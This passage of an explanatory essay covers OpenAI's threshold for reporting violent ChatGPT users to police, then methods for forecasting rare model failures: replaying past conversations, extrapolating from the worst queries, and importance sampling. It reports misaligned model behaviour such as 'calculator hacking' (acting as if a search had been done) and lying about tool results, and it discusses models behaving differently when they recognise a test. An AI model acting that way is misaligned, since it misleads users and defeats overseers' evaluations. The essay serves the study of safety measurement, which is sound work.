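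In one of the cases, OpenAI contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. In another, a teenager in Texas role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He also uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI didn't report him, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

OpenAI can't easily tell from such cases whether its threshold is right. If it refers someone and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. If it doesn't refer someone and nothing happens, the decision looks correct even if the risk was real. The clearest evidence comes from people who attacked someone after OpenAI didn't refer them, but there are very few such people. Their cases show that the threshold was too high for them, but not how many harmless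 people OpenAI would have referred to the police under a lower one.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. O'Leary says the criteria now recognise that a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She adds that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. That is believable, but anyone judging the account now knows what happened next. A better test would be to give the new criteria and a mixture of old cases to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, then count how many cases they would refer.

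OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the whole process. Automated tools flag accounts or conversations, and trained people read them in context. These reviewers can dismiss the case, close the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Each step can miss dangerous cases, just as search terms and later review can each miss responsive documents. The sensitivity of the automated tools is therefore only an upper limit on the share of dangerous users OpenAI reports to the police through this process.

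Referrals have risen sharply. Mint gives the earlier figure as roughly 15 to 30 a year. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, a full year would bring over 800 referrals, at least about 27 times as many as before.

The increase suggests that OpenAI's practice has changed a lot, but it doesn't show how many dangerous people the company still misses. Referrals could rise because of a lower threshold, better screening or more ChatGPT users. The earlier figure comes from unnamed sources and the later one from the company, and they may not measure the same things. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown.

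Even the number of people involved is uncertain. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image when it reports child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house. Its figures on violence would be easier to interpret if it said whether it counts people, accounts or reports.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026), the report will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples, with updates every six months. The most useful data would be the number of accounts at each step, from the first flag to the police referral. OpenAI could also publish what it finds in a random sample of accounts that its tools didn't flag. Of all this information, only the random sample would provide evidence about what the tools miss.

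### Warning signs spread across conversations

A question about the springs in a rifle magazine could come from a hobbyist. It is much more worrying if the same person has recently described shooting people in another conversation, but a screen that scores each conversation separately can't connect the two.

Random samples are also bad at catching such patterns. Suppose someone spreads a plan over 50 conversations, and a researcher samples one conversation in 2,000, about the same share as in the copyright case. The sample has a 2.5% chance of including at least one of the 50, but only about a 0.03% chance of including two or more. Even with two conversations, the researcher couldn't tell that they came from the same person if OpenAI had removed the identifying details.

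The researcher could sample whole accounts instead. At one account in 2,000, the chance of picking this person falls to 0.05%, but if they are picked, the sample contains the entire plan. Sampling accounts makes more sense if the danger is visible only in the pattern across conversations. It is also more intrusive, because someone reads months of one person's conversations.

OpenAI already looks at patterns to detect some kinds of abuse. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks involved in scams, hacking and influence campaigns by tracking their behavior over time. Many of their individual requests, such as translating a text or building a website, could have been innocent. Groups like these leave more evidence than one person does, since they may use many accounts for the same purpose.

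OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes short factual notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes when a later request raises a serious concern. In tests with several simulated conversations, the company says safe responses improved by 52% when the danger was to other people and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the rates before and after. If the 52% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 91% or from 10% to 15%.

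The notes should help ChatGPT respond more carefully, but OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. A short limit protects someone who had one bad week from being treated as dangerous for years. It also means ChatGPT may no longer have notes on the early signs of a plan that takes months. And notes tied to one account can't help when a banned user opens another, unless the company recognises the person.

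The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media created more than a dozen accounts to test whether ChatGPT's teen version would warn parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. None of the accounts produced a timely alert, and only those with weeks of such conversations produced any.

OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to activate, so much of the testing may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The test is an example of planting known cases, and the dispute shows how people can challenge the results when those cases differ from real ones. Even if OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, the results from those linked for long enough still need an explanation. But there were too few of those accounts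 to give a precise failure rate for real teenagers.

### The cost of reading more

Wanting companies to read more conversations after Tumbler Ridge is understandable. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team whom Bond interviewed, argues that the law should require companies to report violent threats instead of leaving them to regulate themselves. A legal duty would at least make it harder for a company to let its own interests influence whether it reports a threat. But without access to the logs, a regulator could check only the cases the company chose to report.

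The case for privacy is also about safety. People tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else, including that they want to die. If they expect a stranger to read the conversation or the police to come to their door, some will stop talking about it, and ChatGPT won't be able to direct them to help. People planning violence can switch to a model that runs on their own computer. More monitoring could therefore drive away some of the people it was meant to find, and mostly expose the conversations of people who are no danger to anyone.

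If OpenAI wanted someone to read one conversation from each of the 1.2 million people a week who show possible signs of suicidal planning, it would need about 800 full-time readers working at the speed of an average document reviewer. These people are in distress, and very few of them will be planning to hurt someone else.

Privacy protections can also be hard to restore once a company or government has weakened them for a good cause. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* notes that people have used child safety to attack privacy before. This history is a reason to ask for evidence that each new kind of monitoring works, but it doesn't show that every kind is unjustified.

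Tumbler Ridge is weak evidence that companies should read everyone's conversations. OpenAI's staff had already read the first account and could have made a different decision about it without extra monitoring. To find the second account, the company would have had to keep better track of someone it had already banned. Both changes affect far fewer people than a general search, so they are the better place to start.

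Random sampling of the unflagged conversations is intrusive in a different way. If readers looked at 300,000 out of 40 billion, each conversation would have about a one in 133,000 chance of being read. OpenAI could first remove names and other identifying details, as it did for the publishers, although people often reveal who they are in what they write. But if a reader then found a plan for an attack, nobody could warn the police about its author unless OpenAI had kept a way to trace the conversation to an account.

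## Forecasting rare model failures from smaller tests

Random samples of past conversations show how often a released model has failed, but a company deciding whether to release a new model wants to know how often it will fail. Because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, the company can ask it the same question 10,000 times and count the dangerous answers, whereas a document in a lawyer's discard pile has the same words at every reading. The company can also give the new model last month's questions before releasing it, or alter a model so that it fails more often.

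Asking a model the same question many times lets testers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer. If a log contains only one answer to a question, and that answer is safe, nobody can tell whether the chance of a dangerous one was zero or one in 50. After 10,000 answers to the same question, the difference is obvious.

### From single queries to a whole deployment

Call whatever a user sends to the model a query, and let p_i be the chance that the model's answer to query i is a failure. If the model generates each answer separately, the chance that all n answers are safe is the product of the n values of 1 − p_i. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

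1 − Π(1 − p_i), multiplied over i from 1 to n

Suppose a company expects a million queries on a dangerous subject, and a few of them are much more likely than the rest to make the model fail.

| Number of queries | Chance of failure for each | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 990,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 9,990 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.50 |

The chance of at least one failure is about 46%, mostly because of the ten worst queries. A test of 1,000 random queries has only a 1% chance of including any of them. A tester who measured the other two groups perfectly but didn't know about the ten would estimate the chance of a failure at about 10%.

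Risk can also build up when no single query is especially likely to fail. If each of the million queries had a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the company should expect one failure on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. So a forecast has to accurately estimate the risk from both the ordinary queries that make up most of the traffic and the few riskiest ones.

### Replaying last month's conversations

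*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI simulates a model's deployment before releasing it. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Language models then grade the replies for each known kind, and the share of replies that show it becomes the forecast. After the release, the same graders measure the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

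One reason to replay real conversations is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. It correctly identified traditional safety and ability tests at least 98.9% of the time.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, made-up facts and lying about what a tool had returned. The sample left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and temporary chats, which people who want to hide their plans might well prefer.

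OpenAI usually tests for disallowed content with difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers compared this test with the replay on nine categories over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed the test and it therefore predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the replay was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

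The typical forecast was also fairly close to the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 replies would be off by that factor if the real rate were 10.

But the replay didn't beat the much simpler forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues are right that large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much, so a company can't rely on the replay for only those.

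The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 predictions before the model's release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new predictions before looking at the outcomes. They later found errors in the figures for both comparison methods, and correcting them made the replay look worse. They published the results at every stage. The forecasts for earlier releases were all retrospective.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

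The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate was 11, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference from the real rate then had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the replay ran on different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this difference.

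Replaying is harder when a model edits files or runs programs, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the company is trying to predict. The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

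Even with a perfect copy of the system, a forecast would assume that next month's users will ask for the same kinds of things as last month's. The GPT-5 releases give some support to this assumption, since changes in the conversations caused much smaller errors than the simulation did. But in a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models during those weeks. A model with a new ability may also attract requests that appear in no old conversation, and replaying more old conversations wouldn't help with those.

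### What the audit could rule out

The known categories are common enough to count. OpenAI doesn't expect these experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers registered a separate prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

They chose that threshold by working backward from the audit. They had about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in at least ten of them. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and divided a 5% risk of error equally among them, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind meets this limit if its true rate is at least 0.00286%, which gives an average of 20 examples in the sample.

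The audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the prediction held. But a rate just below the threshold would still mean nearly 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. The invented log contained only 100 catastrophic conversations in a billion, so a sample of 700,000 would include 0.07 of them on average.

The result also depends on the audit noticing every kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times. The table shows how the threshold changes with the number of examples the audit needs to notice a kind of misbehaviour, keeping the other assumptions the same.

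| Examples needed before the audit notices | Threshold | Cases allowed in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% | 7,600 |
| 10 | 0.003% | 28,600 |
| 100 | 0.018% | 182,000 |

The evidence that ten examples are enough is thin. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the real release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour they measured in any of these releases, and they call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. A better test would be to plant ten examples of each of several invented misbehaviours among the 700,000 and see how many the audit reports.

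### The same method with public conversations

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private logs can instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models. For the three newest models, the resulting misalignment rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations were recorded long before that model existed.

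This is better than one might expect from such old data. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. The method did much worse in six categories involving tool use and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made the grader much worse at judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

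By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure only if the failure occurs in at least 0.003% of replies. This matches the larger audit's threshold only because a single recognised example is enough here. WildChat is already useful for comparing how often different companies' models make ordinary mistakes, but it can't rule out a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

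### Extrapolating from the worst queries

If a failure is too rare to appear in a test, the test may still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to produce a failure, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict how high they would go in a much larger set of queries. Statisticians use similar methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

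The method first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score spreads out very small probabilities so that differences between them become visible. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For many kinds of random quantity, the logarithm of this share becomes nearly a straight line at the top end:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the original probability by the same factor. If the line puts the worst query in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a third, and it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

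| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of failure for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

This table would usefully warn a company that tested 1,000 queries and saw no failures. But the last three rows are extrapolated and depend on the tail staying regular. If one query in 50,000 used a phrase that almost always made the model fail, a test of 1,000 would miss it 98% of the time. The forecast for 100,000 queries would then be one in 460, when the true figure was close to one.

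Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For most of the tests, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text. This takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes.

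Some of the forecasts were very poor. Over the same wider range, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. For a safety decision, forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Using only the top scores was clearly better, but those forecasts were still too low 34% of the time.

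The larger sets of queries came from the same source as the tests, so these experiments didn't test what happens when users change or attackers adapt. They also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, but the table shows how much those forecasts depend on the line continuing.

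### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real WildChat messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for another 2,050 messages, although the second group was only eight times as large.

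Their analysis explains why the two studies could disagree. Chance alone tends to make the forecast too high, because the fitted line is usually too steep. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' results, where forecasts were too high more often than too low. The shape of the tail can raise or lower the forecast, and a rare kind of query missing from the test lowers it. Machine-written requests all generated from one set of instructions may have a more regular tail than messages from real people.

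Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly divide a large set of tasks into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, it typically reduced the error by a factor of 3.3. However, the model can learn to fail predictably only on the kinds of task that appear in the training set.

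### Sampling from a model altered to fail

A forecast from the worst queries needs the probability of failure for each one, and that is expensive to measure by repetition. For a failure with a chance of one in 10,000, it takes 100,000 answers to see about ten examples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the work by taking answers from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often. They then weight each answer to correct for the change, an approach called importance sampling:

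estimated chance of failure = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is a failure and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the altered model's. The weighting works as it does for stored records that a sample deliberately favours, except that the researcher can generate as many new answers as needed.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the altered one fails half the time. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model contains about 250 failures. If each of these was 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The 250 failures then add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 answers gives one in 10,000, the original model's true failure rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

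In Angell and colleagues' experiments, the method matched simple repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary answers to each query and left out queries where none of these answers failed. If a failure has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, 10,000 answers would include no example of it 37% of the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the method works for moderately rare failures, but the method also produced estimates far below one in a million, which this comparison could not check.

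The estimate is also reliable only if the altered model produces each of the original's kinds of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Suppose the original has two kinds of failure, each with a chance of one in 10,000, and the alteration makes only the first more common. A sample of 500 will usually miss the second kind, and the estimate will be half the true rate. About 5% of the time, the sample will include one failure of the second kind with nearly full weight, and the estimate will be about ten times too high. Mixing in some of the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, makes the estimate right on average but doesn't remove this problem.

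Angell and colleagues also tested how many failures a single answer can miss. They repeatedly gave five small, openly available models a standard set of harmful requests. Over many answers per request, 6 to 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful answer as when each model gave only its most likely answer. One safe answer is therefore weak evidence of safety, but the exact numbers depend heavily on the grader. If a grader wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests that never produced a harmful answer would appear to have failed at least once in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes, and the weighting they use can't correct for those mistakes.

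Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change its chance of failure by several powers of ten, so a measurement for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will handle another user's. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, with good accuracy. This supports Jones and colleagues' general approach, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put versions of nearly every original request in both.

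Altering a model this way requires access to its internal workings, which companies seldom give to outsiders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It generates random prompts, keeps those closest to causing a failure, makes small changes to them, and selects again. If it keeps one prompt in ten in each of five rounds, the final group represents one in 100,000 of the original distribution. The researchers used this method to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers. However, the prompts come from a mathematical formula rather than real users, and the researchers say their probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often the failure will happen in use.

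### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Someone choosing between these methods has to decide which errors are worse. Suppose the true chance of a failure is one in a million, and one method estimates zero while another estimates one in 10,000. The second method's squared error, the usual measure, is about 10,000 times larger, but the estimate of zero could lead a company to ignore a real danger. Measures based on ratios instead penalize an estimate of zero infinitely, which makes it impossible to compare averages.

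Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that avoids both problems. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily low estimates are penalized relative to high ones. An estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when α is 2. Each error is also weighted so that being wrong by a factor of ten carries a similar penalty whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

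One study compared several methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular unlikely word. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the study's own new method was best on two of three models and tied for best on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Both results are valid, so a company should decide how much each kind of error matters before it compares methods. Otherwise, it could choose the penalty under which its favourite wins.

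The same issue affects the comparison between replaying conversations and assuming no change. OpenAI's researchers averaged a score that gives common misbehaviour much more influence than rare misbehaviour. Made-up facts, which occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies, affected the result about 70 times as much as extremism, which occurred in fewer than five. This weighting is reasonable for predicting the total number of incidents, but it would be a poor choice if one extremist answer could do more harm than many made-up facts.

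Calculating any such score also requires knowing the true probability. Parulekar and Liu knew it because earlier researchers had run these tiny models, with one to four layers, more than four billion times on each kind of input. Nobody can run a large model enough times to measure a failure that happens once in a billion conversations, so a company has to assume that a method that is accurate on measurable failures is just as accurate on the ones it can't measure.

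### Failures that nobody has defined

Almost all of these methods start with a failure that someone can describe. Graders have to be told what to look for, extrapolation requires a probability that can be measured, and an altered model has to be made worse in a particular way. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes defining the event the first stage of any analysis. Its example is an estimate of how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. A formula can measure reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences, but no formula recognises every kind of answer that could lead to a catastrophe.

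The audit of replayed conversations is the exception, since it looks for misbehaviour that has no name yet. But it needs repeated examples, and the researchers replay only one reply at a time, so it could miss a harm spread across many conversations. Judging what a model intended may also get harder if future models reason in ways that people and graders can't follow.

OpenAI therefore recommends also using red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail. A red team can discover a failure that no ordinary user has yet caused, but this doesn't show how often it would happen in normal use. Once someone has described the failure, the company can write instructions for a grader, replay old conversations and estimate the rate, as OpenAI's researchers did for calculator hacking in earlier models. Learning what to look for from real cases works well when the first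 few do little harm, but a company can't wait for a catastrophic failure to happen first.
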